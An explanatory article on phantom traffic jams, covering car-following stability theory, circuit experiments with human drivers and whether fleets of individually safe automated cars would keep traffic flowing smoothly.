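# Phantom traffic jams and fleets of individually safe self-driving cars

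## Phantom jams, car-following and the question of fleet safety

A phantom jam is a stop-and-go wave in road traffic that forms without an accident, a bottleneck or any other visible cause. It forms because each driver reacts a little late and a little too strongly to the car ahead, so a barely noticeable change of speed at the head of a line can become a full stop further back.

The effect matters to makers of automated cars because an automated car also follows the car ahead and can enlarge or reduce a disturbance that it passes on. Engineers may be able to prove that such a car will never hit the one in front, but that would not show that a road full of them would flow smoothly. It is even less clear whether a wave in such traffic would be a safety failure or only a nuisance.

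### From a light brake to a standstill

Four cars, A, B, C and D, are driving in one lane at 90 km/h with 37.5 metres between each car and the next. The driver of A, at the front, lifts a foot from the accelerator and slows by 5 km/h for a few seconds. The driver of B needs about a second to notice and respond, during which B keeps its old speed and the gap shrinks. Matching A's speed would now leave B too close, so B's driver slows by more than A did, say by 6.5 km/h, to restore the gap. C's driver also responds late, to a larger dip in speed, and slows by about 8.5 km/h, and D's driver slows by about 11. These numbers are only illustrative, but if each dip is 1.3 times the one before, the twelfth car in the line comes almost to a halt, even though no driver has made an obvious mistake.

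In idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), an interview from a German science news service, the mathematician Benjamin Seibold of Temple University gives the same account, in which one car brakes lightly, the cars behind brake harder, and eventually waves run back along the road. He says this happens only if the traffic is already unstable. In stable traffic, the dips in speed shrink from car to car, and the effect of A's moment of inattention dies out. Engineers call a line of cars string stable when speed changes shrink, or at least do not grow, as they pass down it.

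A phantom jam moves backwards while the cars in it move forwards. Cars pull away one after another at the front, and new ones arrive and stop at the rear, so the jam persists. *Traffic jams*, a review of the mathematics of the subject (Orosz, Wilson and Stépán, 2010), gives 15 to 20 km/h as the characteristic speed at which such waves travel against the traffic, and illustrates them with data from the M25 motorway around London. A simple model in the same review gives a similar speed by dividing the length of road that one stopped car takes up by the time drivers like to keep between themselves and the car ahead. If a stopped car takes up 7 metres (5 for the car and 2 for the space in front of it) and drivers keep 1.5 seconds, the wave moves back 7 metres every 1.5 seconds, or about 17 km/h.

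### Gaps, density and the ring road

The gap is the distance from a car's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. Orosz and colleagues, like many traffic researchers, call this distance the headway. The time headway is the time a car needs, at its present speed, to cover the gap. The four cars above have gaps of 37.5 metres and travel at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, so their time headway is 1.5 seconds. Density is the number of cars on a kilometre of road, and flow is the number that pass a fixed point in an hour. In steady traffic, flow equals density times speed. If each of the four cars is 5 metres long, there is one car every 42.5 metres, so density is about 24 cars per kilometre and flow is about 2,100 cars per hour. In a standing jam where each car and its gap take up 7 metres, density rises above 140 cars per kilometre and flow falls to zero.

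A car-following model is an equation that gives a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the relative speed of that car. In such a model, a car affects the one behind it but, short of a collision, never the one ahead. The model involves three times of similar length, which Orosz and colleagues warn against confusing. The reaction time, which passes before the driver responds, is 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The relaxation time, which arises because a car cannot change speed instantly, is 1 to 10 seconds. The time headway that drivers like to keep is 1 to 2 seconds.

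Measurements give some evidence that dense traffic is unstable. When researchers plot flow against density for the A5 autobahn near Frankfurt, the points follow a curve in light traffic but scatter widely in dense traffic. Orosz and colleagues attribute the scatter to instability. In theory, a steady, evenly spaced flow may exist at those densities, but real traffic drifts away from it into waves. Other researchers interpret the scatter as a separate phase of multi-lane traffic, though that explanation is also disputed. The instability explanation would gain support if the same pattern appeared on a single-lane road without junctions.

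A ring road is a closed single-lane circuit, real or simulated, with a fixed number of cars and no entrances or exits. On an ordinary motorway, a sceptic can nearly always blame a jam on a slip road, a hill or somebody changing lanes, but a uniform circuit has none of these. The circuit's length and the number of cars also keep the density constant and set the average gap, which an experimenter can change while leaving everything else alone. Orosz and colleagues did this in simulation with 33 identical cars and found that a model with a realistic driver delay reproduced the main features of the autobahn plot on a single lane. A Japanese team had already produced a jam with 22 real cars on a circuit.

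A ring can also stand in for a very long road, because the first car follows the last and the line never ends. On an open road, though, a disturbance can travel down the line and leave calm traffic where it began, while on a ring it always comes round again. In the simplest models, which have no reaction delays, the condition for stability is still the same for a large ring, an endless road and a line of cars behind a leader. This is much of the reason for trusting results from rings.

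### Which automated cars are on the road

Automated cars in late 2026 fall into three broad kinds that differ in who is responsible for the driving and how their software was developed. Nearly all drive in mixed traffic, sharing the road with human drivers.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), the simplest of these, is a driver-assistance system that sets the car's speed by tracking the gap to the car ahead, while the driver steers and stays responsible. Engineers have traditionally written its behaviour as an explicit rule. An ACC car reacts with a delay, as a driver does, because sensing, computing and moving the brakes all take time. Orosz and colleagues note that modellers usually assume human drivers are aware of their own speed immediately and of the car ahead only after a delay, but apply the same delay to both for ACC.

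Supervised driver assistance goes further. The car steers, changes speed and handles junctions, but a human must watch and be ready to take over. The best-documented example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives 1.48 million active subscriptions at the end of June, counting outright purchases but not free trials, and states that the system does not make the car autonomous. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD In North America* gives 1.74 million worldwide by the end of September. That is about one for every six of the little over 10 million cars Tesla has delivered in its history. Subscription numbers don't measure distance driven with the system, and some subscribers may seldom switch it on.

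Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In September, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 270 million miles (about 435 million km) autonomously. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) presents figures from the Californian regulator, which show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September alone. Nearly half of the miles had no passenger on board, but an empty car affects the traffic behind it as much as a full one. Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. It had covered nearly 3.2 million km without a driver by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an article on the company's third-quarter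 results.

Few of these robotaxis now use freeways, where phantom jams are most familiar. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, reported that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, including Los Angeles and Phoenix. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, adds that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market but still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. At the end of 2026, the great majority of automated cars that can worsen or calm a phantom jam on an American freeway therefore have a human in the driver's seat.

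Some of this driving comes from learned controllers, which are driving policies, usually neural networks, that engineers obtain by imitation (fitting them to recorded driving) or by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) instead of writing explicit rules. Tesla's report suggests this approach when it describes a software version for older cars that "distills the driving behavior" of the version for newer ones, since distillation normally means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Waymo also relies on neural networks, though it is harder to tell from outside how far they, and not written rules, determine the speed and gap of its cars. An analyst can often calculate directly from a written ACC rule whether a line of cars will amplify a disturbance, but a network with millions of parameters has no such short formula, so the analyst has to test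 it or verify it by other means.

### Three questions about a fleet of safe cars

A per-vehicle safety guarantee is a proof that one car will not leave a set of safe states, given stated assumptions about itself and other road users. In car-following, the safe states are roughly those in which the gap is long enough for the car to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as the proof assumes it might. If every automated car in a fleet had such a proof, someone asking whether the fleet is safe could be asking whether the safety of each car implies smooth flow, whether each car's guarantee still holds inside a wave, or whether the guarantee protects the people driving behind.

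Cars that avoid collisions do not necessarily keep traffic flowing smoothly. In the example of the four cars, none came close to touching another, yet the wave grew. A proof of safety requires more than the absence of collisions on one occasion, but it mainly constrains the gap between cars, which must not become too short for their speed. Whether waves grow depends on how strongly each car responds to changes in the speed of the car ahead. Safety guarantees do not even require traffic to move, since a motorway full of parked cars would satisfy them all. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury-causing crashes, but even if that figure is accurate, it does not show whether the cars damp waves or amplify them.

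A jam without a crash is a failure of the fleet's function, which is to move people, because a wave slows the cars and makes them brake needlessly. Calling it a safety failure as well requires evidence. Bunched traffic and sudden brake lights feel dangerous, but cars in a jam move slowly, and a wave in which everyone keeps enough distance injures no one. The jam could become dangerous in at least two ways, which correspond to the other two questions.

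The wave may break the assumptions behind the guarantee. A proof might assume a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, or on the delay in the car's own sensors and brakes. In a wave, a car stops and starts repeatedly, often at short gaps, and an assumption that was reasonable for steady cruising may fail. The guarantee holds in any traffic that meets all the assumptions, but if one fails, the proof no longer applies to the car. If engineers have trained a learned controller mostly on smooth traffic, its training data also contain few examples of the states that a wave produces, and good behaviour in ordinary tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in those states.

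In mixed traffic, many of the drivers behind automated cars are human, and no proof of safety covers them. Suppose a human driver follows an automated car at 90 km/h with a time headway of 1 second and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, both within the ranges that Orosz and colleagues give. The gap is 25 metres, and the driver covers 37.5 metres before beginning to brake. If the automated car brakes to a standstill and both cars brake equally hard, the human driver hits it. The driver stays safe only if the car ahead brakes gently or briefly, and a guarantee that covers only the automated car's distance to the vehicle in front does not limit how hard the automated car may brake.

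## How small speed changes grow into stop-and-go waves

Whether a driver brakes harder than the driver ahead depends on the rule that sets the car's speed. For a simple rule, a little algebra gives the answer in advance. The standard example is the optimal velocity model, which Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, write with an extra term for relative speed:

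acceleration = A (V(h) − v) + B (u − v)

Here h is the gap, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. V(h) is the speed the driver would choose at that gap if nothing were changing. The first term brings the car's speed towards V(h) at a rate set by A. If A is 0.6 per second, a driver going 1 m/s too slowly for the gap accelerates at 0.6 m/s². The relaxation time is 1/A, here about 1.7 seconds. The second term makes the driver brake when closing in on the car ahead, even if the gap is still comfortable, and accelerate when the car ahead pulls away. B sets the strength of that response.

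V is zero at very short gaps, rises as the gap grows and levels off at the speed the driver prefers on an empty road. Zheng and colleagues use a smooth curve that rises from zero at 5 metres to 30 m/s (108 km/h) at 35 metres. If every car has the same gap h and drives at V(h), both terms are zero and no car accelerates. This state, called uniform flow, is always a solution of the model. A phantom jam can form only if some disturbance of uniform flow grows.

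### From one car to the next

To find out whether small disturbances grow, mathematicians linearise the model, meaning that they replace the curve V by its tangent at the present gap. The slope of that tangent, V′, is the change in desired speed for each metre of extra gap. Suppose the speed of the car ahead swings gently around the uniform speed with amplitude y, the follower's speed swings with amplitude x, and the gap swings with amplitude z. All three swing at the same angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. In the usual notation of complex numbers, which keeps track of timing as well as size, taking a rate of change means multiplying by iω. The gap changes at the difference between the two speeds, and the follower's speed changes according to the model:

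iω z = y − x

iω x = A V′ z − A x + B (y − x)

Eliminating z leaves the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's, which engineers call the transfer function:

T = x / y = (A V′ + iωB) / (A V′ − ω² + iω(A + B))

The size of T is the amplification per car. If it is 1.1 at some frequency, each car's swing is a tenth larger than that of the car ahead, and after n cars the swing has grown by a factor of 1.1 to the power n. String stability requires that the size of T never exceed 1 at any frequency. Squaring the top and bottom of the fraction and subtracting the one from the other gives

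bottom² − top² = ω² (ω² + A (A + 2B − 2V′))

If this is negative, the top is larger and the swing grows. For fast swings ω² is large and the expression is positive, so the follower smooths them out. The danger lies in slow swings, for which ω² is nearly zero and only the last bracket counts. No swing grows, however slow, if

A + 2B ≥ 2V′

This is the string-stability condition for the model. It is easier to satisfy when drivers respond quickly to errors in speed (large A) or to the relative speed of the car ahead (large B), and harder when their desired speed depends steeply on the gap. Satisfying the inequality does not rule out collisions, and avoiding them requires separate conditions on A and B.

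The condition is easier to judge for drivers who aim for a fixed time headway T₀. They go 1/T₀ metres per second faster for each extra metre of gap, so V′ is 1/T₀. If they ignored relative speed (B = 0), their relaxation time could be at most half their time headway for traffic to stay stable. At a headway of 1.5 seconds, that limit is 0.75 seconds, below the 1 to 10 seconds that Orosz and colleagues give as realistic. Ordinary following is therefore close to stable only because drivers also respond to relative speed. With A at 0.6 per second and the same headway, stability requires B to be at least 0.37 per second.

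Other car-following models have different formulas but lead to the same test, which uses three coefficients of the model near uniform flow. The first, a₁, is the rise in acceleration for each extra metre of gap. The second, a₂, is the fall in acceleration for each extra metre per second of the car's own speed, including the effect of that speed on the relative speed. The third, a₃, is the rise in acceleration for each extra metre per second of the speed of the car ahead. Zheng and colleagues assume that a₁ is positive and that a₂ is larger than a₃, as sensible driving requires, and give the condition as

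a₂² − a₃² − 2a₁ ≥ 0

In the optimal velocity model, a₁ = A V′, a₂ = A + B and a₃ = B, so the left-hand side becomes A (A + 2B − 2V′), as before.

A common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and others introduced in 2000. Its parameters are quantities that a driver would recognise: a maximum acceleration a, a comfortable deceleration b, a top speed, a standstill gap s₀ and a desired time headway T₀. The rule is

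acceleration = a (1 − (v / top speed)⁴ − (wanted gap / h)²)

where the wanted gap is s₀ + v T₀ + v (v − u) / (2√(ab)). It grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. Take a speed of 10 m/s, a top speed of 30 m/s, a standstill gap of 2 metres, a headway of 1.5 seconds and a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the three coefficients fail the test, and with 2 m/s² they pass. In this model, sluggish cars are the ones that make waves.

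### Why waves need a certain density

V′ depends on the gap, and so stability depends on how crowded the road is. In very dense traffic everyone is nearly stationary, and an extra metre makes little difference to the desired speed. On a nearly empty road everyone already drives at top speed, and an extra metre makes no difference. V is steep only in between. Zheng and colleagues set A to 0.6 and B to 0.9 per second in their simulations, so A + 2B is 2.4 per second. Their curve for V then gives these results:

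| Gap | Speed in uniform flow | 2V′ (per second) | Small disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 km/h | 1.57 | shrink |
| 15 m | 27 km/h | 2.72 | grow |
| 20 m | 54 km/h | 3.14 | grow |
| 25 m | 81 km/h | 2.72 | grow |
| 30 m | 101 km/h | 1.57 | shrink |

Traffic is unstable when the gap between cars is about 13 to 27 metres, which is 32 to 55 cars per kilometre if the cars are 5 metres long. The same drivers, without changing their habits, produce waves inside that range and smooth traffic at lower or higher densities.

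Growth is slow even in the middle of the range. At a gap of 20 metres, the worst swing has a period of about 14 seconds, and each car enlarges it by only 2.4 per cent. No driver would notice that difference, yet over 100 cars it makes the swing eleven times as large. The example of cars A to D used growth of 30 per cent per car, so it showed within a dozen cars what may take a long queue of real ones. These figures depend on the assumed curve, which is rather steep in the middle. At 20 metres, the desired speed rises with the gap as fast as it would for a driver who wanted a headway of 0.64 seconds.

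If an adaptive cruise control keeps a fixed time headway, V is a straight line, so V′ is the same at every gap between standstill and the set speed. Whether small speed changes grow then depends much more on whether the driver chooses a short or long headway setting than on the density.

### Only waves that fit the ring

On an endless line, waves of any length can grow, and the condition above has to hold for the longest of them. On a ring road, the delays between neighbouring cars must also add up to a whole number of cycles over the lap, so that the swing in speed is in step with itself when it returns to the car where it began. With N cars, each car can lag the one ahead by 1/N of a cycle, 2/N, and so on. The longest possible wave has one crest and one trough on the whole ring, and it is the first to become unstable when there are no reaction delays.

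Because the very longest waves do not fit, a ring is slightly more stable than an endless line of the same drivers at the same gap. From the ring formula of Orosz and colleagues, small disturbances die out as long as V′ stays below

½ (A + 2B) (1 + ((A + 2B) / A) tan²(π/N))

When B is zero, meaning drivers ignore relative speed, this simplifies to A / (1 + cos(2π/N)). The limit is then 0.500A for an endless line and about 0.510A for 22 cars, so a circuit of 22 such drivers would closely approximate an endless road.

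The correction grows when drivers do respond to relative speed. With the values of Zheng and colleagues, it raises the limit on V′ by 8 per cent for 22 cars. At a gap of 20 metres, a ring of 11 such cars is stable and a ring of 12 is not, even with the same drivers and density. Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2022), in *Stability of multi-population traffic flows*, found the same effect in rings that mix two kinds of driver. A mixture can be stable with a few cars but become unstable when the number of cars and the road length increase together, and they warn that small experiments could lead researchers to underestimate how unstable traffic is. A jam on a small ring is therefore good evidence that the same drivers would jam on a long road, but smooth flow on a small ring is weaker evidence that they would not.

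### Late reactions and slow brakes

The equations so far assume that drivers respond instantly. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) adds a reaction time to a simulation of seven cars. Late responses made cars B, C and D brake too hard, and here they also make drivers overshoot when they speed up again. The seventh car gets so close to the sixth that it has to stop, which starts a stop-and-go wave.

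*Virtual Rings on Highways* (Molnár, Hopka and colleagues, 2022) includes such a delay in the transfer function. The condition for the slowest swings is still A + 2B ≥ 2V′, because a one-second delay hardly matters in a swing that lasts several minutes. But the delay adds further conditions at higher frequencies, and a car that meets the first condition can still fail these.

Their values for a typical human driver are 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 per second for V′, with a delay of 0.8 seconds. Without the delay in the formula, this driver amplifies only swings longer than a minute, and by at most 0.2 per cent per car, so a swing takes more than 350 cars to double. With the delay, the driver amplifies every swing longer than about 7 seconds. The fastest-growing swing has a period of 11 seconds and grows by 3 per cent per car, so it doubles every 23 cars. In *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response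 of Automated Vehicle Car-following*, Li and Zhou (2025) found that oscillations in recorded trajectories from American freeways are mostly this slow, with frequencies below 0.1 hertz, or periods above 10 seconds.

Automated cars also respond late. *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) shows that if an ACC car's delay in carrying out a command may be as long as τ, no choice of controller gains makes a line of such cars string stable at a time headway shorter than 2τ. If the engine and brakes may respond half a second late, string stability requires a headway of at least one second.

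The model with a small A shows where this limit comes from. The condition for slow swings then requires B to be at least 1/T₀. The delay also limits B to at most 1/(2τ), because a car that reacts both late and strongly overshoots. B can meet both conditions only if T₀ is at least 2τ, so a stronger response cannot make up for a slow actuator.

In cooperative ACC, the car ahead transmits its acceleration by radio, which reduces the shortest usable headway to 2τ/(1 + k), where k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the follower gives to the message. As k approaches 1, this headway approaches half the limit for ordinary ACC. Orosz and colleagues note that longer delays can make short waves, with many crests on one ring, grow before long ones. With still longer delays, a single car may fail to settle to a steady speed even when the car ahead holds a constant speed.

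### Disturbances above a threshold

The tangent approximates V well only when disturbances are small. Orosz and colleagues also studied the full equations for their 33 simulated cars, including a driver delay, and found ranges of density in which traffic is bistable. In those ranges, uniform flow survives small disturbances, but a stop-and-go wave also persists once it has formed, so which one a driver meets depends on what happened earlier.

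A third solution lies between the two, a weak wave in which each driver in turn taps the brake. It is unstable, so no one would see it last on a real road, but it marks the threshold above which a disturbance grows into a full jam instead of dying out. Orosz and colleagues simulated traffic with an average gap 4.7 times the gap at standstill, where linear theory predicted that uniform flow would be stable. They started all the cars in uniform flow except one, whose speed and gap they reduced by more than the threshold. The dip grew as it travelled back through the cars and became a permanent stop-and-go wave. *Bifurcation Phenomena in Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flows* gives exact solutions for all three flows in a version of the model with a time lag, so the result does not rest on simulation alone.

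The threshold shrinks to zero as the density approaches the point where uniform flow becomes linearly unstable. It grows as the density moves away from that point, until no disturbance can sustain a jam. The driver's reaction time considerably widens the bistable ranges. Orosz and colleagues found that without it, these ranges nearly vanish unless the modeller carefully tunes other parameters. They also found that throughout these ranges, adding cars to the ring makes a fully grown jam longer but barely changes the speeds inside and outside it.

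Huang and Hu (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, get similar results from different assumptions. They model each driver as weighing progress against the risk of collision a little over a second ahead, and fit the weights to the recorded movements of the 22 cars in the Japanese circuit experiment. In their simulations, uniform flow is linearly unstable between 90 and 134 cars per kilometre, but stop-and-go waves can persist from 82 to 146. Between 82 and 90 cars per kilometre, traffic may flow smoothly or in waves, and the waves bring a lower average speed and more braking. Both are also possible between 134 and 146, but this range matters less in practice because the average gap there is shorter than a car.

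Huang and Hu disturbed the traffic by having one car brake at 1 m/s² for six seconds. With 28 cars on a 314-metre circuit, the wave died away when drivers wanted to go at 9 m/s but lasted indefinitely when they wanted to go at 10 m/s. They conclude that string stability does not always prevent stop-and-go waves. Both theoretical results apply to identical drivers who make no random errors, and only experiments can show whether real drivers have such a threshold.

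Bistability means that a system can pass a gentle test and still fail on the road. Suppose a line of automated cars follows a leader that slows by 5 km/h for a few seconds, and the dip shrinks from car to car. That shows string stability only for dips of about that size at that density. If the cars are bistable at that density, a lorry that cuts in sharply could still start a jam that does not dissolve. In a better test, the leader would brake hard as well as gently, at several densities, and the line would be long enough to show whether a large dip grows or shrinks.

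Large disturbances can also turn out milder than linear theory predicts. Li and Zhou studied automated cars whose acceleration or speed reaches a limit during the swing. In linear theory, small and large swings are amplified equally. But a real car can brake or accelerate only so hard, and its speed must stay between zero and its maximum, so once it reaches a limit it passes on a smaller swing than the theory predicts. In their simulations, with acceleration limited to 5 m/s² in either direction, the linear method increasingly overstated the amplification as the leader's swings grew. An engineer who relied on it could therefore reject a line of cars that does not enlarge large swings. Bistability causes the opposite error, and a single test at one strength of braking would not reveal either error.

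### Is instability really the cause?

According to the theory above, if each car multiplies the swing in speed by the same factor, the swing should grow slowly at first and then ever faster along the line, until the cars reach a standstill or their top speed. A plot of the swing against position in the line should therefore bend upwards at first. In an experiment with 25 cars on an open road, the curve bent downwards, because the standard deviation of their speeds grew quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly.

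*Theoretical investigation, simulation and empirical analysis of the growth pattern* (2018) describes linear instability as the accepted explanation for over half a century, and concludes from this finding that the explanation is questionable. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) reports the same growth pattern from a second experiment, in which drivers were told to follow closely, and *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) reports it from cars on American freeways.

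The rival explanation is noise. Drivers do not hold a speed or a gap exactly, so each adds small errors when following the car ahead. If every driver passed on the speed changes of the car ahead unchanged and added an independent error, the spread of speeds would grow with the square root of the number of cars. It would double between the first car and the fourth, and double again by the sixteenth, so a plot of spread against number of cars would bend downwards.

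*The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity* (2017) compares the explanations by switching on one mechanism at a time in simulations of a platoon experiment. With string instability alone, the curve of speed variation along the platoon bent upwards, contrary to the measurements. With random acceleration noise alone, it bent downwards and nearly matched them, except that the speeds of the first few cars varied too much. A third mechanism, action points, fit best. It assumes that drivers adjust their acceleration only when the situation has changed enough for them to notice.

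Noise need not be the whole explanation either. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) finds that random factors dominate in the 25-car platoon while swings are small, but compete with drivers' efforts to match the speed of the car ahead when swings are larger. *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022) shows that models with noise can reproduce the downward bend in the curve for a 51-car platoon. It also mentions a 2020 model that reproduces the bend without explicit noise, by describing drivers and vehicles in more detail. The shape of the curve is therefore evidence against instability as the only cause of growth in these platoons, but it does not establish that noise is the cause.

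The two mechanisms can also work together. Suppose each driver adds an independent error and also enlarges the incoming swing by 2.4 per cent, as in the example above. The spread then grows by less with each car for about the first 15 cars, while the added errors dominate, and by more with each car after that. A short platoon might show only the effect of the added errors, even if compound growth would take over further back. With 51 cars, the accelerating growth should be visible, unless amplification is weaker than in the example or the cars reach their limits first.

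The dispute matters less for the design of automated cars than for the theory of traffic. A car that amplifies speed swings also amplifies other drivers' noise, so low amplification is desirable either way. If noise is the main source, however, string stability alone doesn't guarantee smooth traffic. In a line where each car passes on 98 per cent of the speed swing ahead of it and adds its own error, the spread of speeds still builds up to five times the error of a single driver. A steady automated car would then help partly by adding less noise.

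Differences between drivers complicate both accounts. Ehrhardt and Tordeux (2024), in *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models*, list them as a third possible cause of waves, beside noise and the combination of delay and relaxation, which they describe as the consensus explanation. In one of their models, each driver's acceleration is a common rule multiplied by a personal factor. Stability depends on the average of the inverses of those factors, so sluggish drivers affect it more than brisk ones. If half the drivers have a factor of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average response is normal, but the line needs a stability margin a third larger than a line of identical drivers. Hayat and colleagues also found that a small minority of aggressive drivers can destabilise otherwise very stable traffic. The drivers' order on the road makes no difference, because the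 total amplification is the product of each car's contribution.

The physicist Boris Kerner's three-phase theory departs further from the models above by rejecting the assumption that steady traffic has one speed for each gap. It divides traffic into free flow, synchronised flow (dense but moving) and wide moving jams, and it replaces the optimal velocity model's curve V with a whole area of possible combinations of density and flow. Some research on noise also drops the single curve, on the grounds that drivers are indifferent to the exact gap as long as it is neither too short nor too long. Without the curve there is no V′, so the condition A + 2B ≥ 2V′ cannot be stated. Kerner's critics, including Schönhof and Helbing, reject synchronised flow as a separate phase, and Orosz and colleagues reproduced the scatter in the autobahn data without it.

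## Test-circuit experiments that produced jams without a bottleneck

An experiment can show whether ordinary drivers produce a jam on a road that has nothing else to cause one. Japanese researchers tested this on a flat, circular lane at an automotive college. *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) describes the run that became the standard demonstration of a phantom jam.

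### 22 cars on 230 metres

The circular lane was 230 metres long and held 22 cars. A 360-degree video camera at the centre recorded them. The drivers first settled at about 30 km/h with nearly equal spacing. After that, their only instructions were to follow the car ahead safely and try to maintain their cruising speed. Traffic flowed smoothly for a while, then small differences in spacing appeared and grew until several cars had to stop briefly. The resulting jam stayed about five cars long and moved backwards at roughly 20 km/h, while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. A run with 23 cars produced a jam that moved at the same speed.

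Motorway jams also travel at about 20 km/h, which Sugiyama and colleagues take as a sign that the small jam on the test circuit behaves like a large one. That inference is reasonable, but the similar speeds do not show that the two begin in the same way, because a jam behind a lane closure would move at about the same speed.

The number of cars at which jams formed is better evidence for the theory. The team had used the optimal velocity model to estimate beforehand that jams would set in at about 20 cars. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues found no jam with 20 cars, according to *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, their Japanese report on the same runs. A jam did form with 23 cars. One slow driver dissolved it, but it soon came back.

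Accounts of the 22-car experiment differ on how long the jam took to form, probably because they measure from different moments. Sugiyama and colleagues show the jam three minutes after a picture of smooth flow. An earlier report by 福井, 市川 and colleagues, *渋滞形成のサーキット実験* ("Circuit experiment on jam formation"), gives five minutes. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, by Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), gives roughly ten minutes from the start.

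In Nakayama and colleagues' detailed data, speeds varied a good deal at first, and dense patches formed and vanished. Then all the cars ran fast and evenly for a while. A fast driver, an average one and a slow one held almost the same speed at different gaps. The lasting jam grew from a small disturbance in this even flow. Nakayama and colleagues suggest that in uneven traffic the open stretches absorb a jam before it can grow, so a jam needs a long enough line of closely spaced cars to grow. The idea rests mainly on one run, because the change from smooth to jammed flow was much less distinct with 23 cars.

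The even flow might have been bistable, or it might have been unstable, with a disturbance that took minutes to grow large enough to see. Nobody applied a measured disturbance, so the results fit either explanation.

### Ten to forty cars in a baseball stadium

To find the density at which jams begin, members of the same group moved indoors in December 2009. They took the pitching mound and artificial turf out of the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium, and laid out a circuit of 314 metres. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, report 19 sessions over two days, most of them between 6 and 17 minutes long, with 10 to 40 cars. A laser scanner at the centre measured each car's position five times a second to within 16 centimetres. Fifty-two students took turns in identical small Toyotas, with instructions to drive safely in their own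 manner and aim for 30 km/h. The sessions in the main analysis gave these results:

| Cars | Cars per km | Sessions | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 32 to 38 | 4 | smooth |
| 25 | 80 | 1 | smooth |
| 28 | 89 | 2 | one nearly smooth, one with jams that dissolved and re-formed |
| 30 | 96 | 2 | one with a clear stop-and-go wave, one that alternated between jams and smooth flow |
| 32 | 102 | 2 | slow-moving jams |
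| 34 | 108 | 3 | two with jams that came and went, one with cars at a standstill |

Tadaki and colleagues place the critical density between 25 and 28 cars on the circuit, or 80 to 90 cars per kilometre. On a Japanese expressway where free-flowing traffic moved at 120 km/h, jams began at about 25 cars per kilometre. Cars in the dome ran freely at about 40 km/h, and a car going three times as fast needs about three times the spacing. The dome result is therefore equivalent to 27 to 30 cars per kilometre at expressway speed, close to the expressway figure. The lower end of the dome estimate is weakly supported because only one ten-minute session had 25 cars and none had 26 or 27.

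The table leaves out five sessions from the first day, with 20 to 40 cars, in which speeds did not vary more as the circuit filled up. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extreme caution, since the drivers did not seem to be going at the speed they wanted, and left these sessions out of the main analysis. The optimal velocity model allows for such an effect, because traffic is more stable when drivers' desired speed rises less steeply with the gap. But the researchers excluded the sessions after seeing the results. Thirty cars circulated on both days and produced large swings in speed only on the second, so density alone does not determine whether a jam forms.

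Drivers' caution may also explain why traffic crept round evenly in the 40-car session, which took place on the first day. Some models predict that very dense traffic is stable, but Tadaki and colleagues do not claim that the session confirms this.

In *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows*, Tadaki (2016) looked for jams too weak to see in a plot of the cars' paths. In smooth traffic, a car's speed was unrelated to that of cars more than one or two places away. In stop-and-go traffic, speeds were related all the way round the circuit, with slow cars inside the jam and fast cars opposite it. By this test, even the 28-car session that looked smooth contained very weak jams. One 34-car session started with a jam, which began to dissolve after less than four minutes. Traffic then flowed almost smoothly until a distinct new jam formed about nine minutes into the session.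 The cars had entered one at a time behind a slow leader, which may have caused the first jam but can hardly explain the second.

With 28 and 30 cars, the circuit had both smooth and jammed flow at the same density. Tadaki and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of bistability and called the smooth flow metastable. But drivers' random errors could also explain it, by making weak jams form and dissolve. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to disturb the same traffic gently and then harder.

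### A ring on a straight road

*Connected Vehicle Experiments on Virtual Rings* (Szaksz, Molnár and colleagues, 2025) approximated a test circuit at motorway speed, using three cars driving one behind another on a straight road. Molnár and colleagues had previously studied this arrangement only in simulation. The front car is automated and receives the last car's position and speed by radio ten times a second. Its controller responds as if the last car were directly ahead of it, at whatever gap would complete a ring of fixed length. When the last driver brakes, the front car brakes too, then the middle car, and then the last car again.

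The virtual ring was 90 metres long, including the three cars, and speeds reached 25 m/s (90 km/h). At that speed on a real circle of the same length, the sideways acceleration would have been about 4.5 g, more than ten times what drivers find comfortable. The virtual ring spared the two human drivers this acceleration. It is also safer than a real ring because the automated car has no car physically in front of it to hit.

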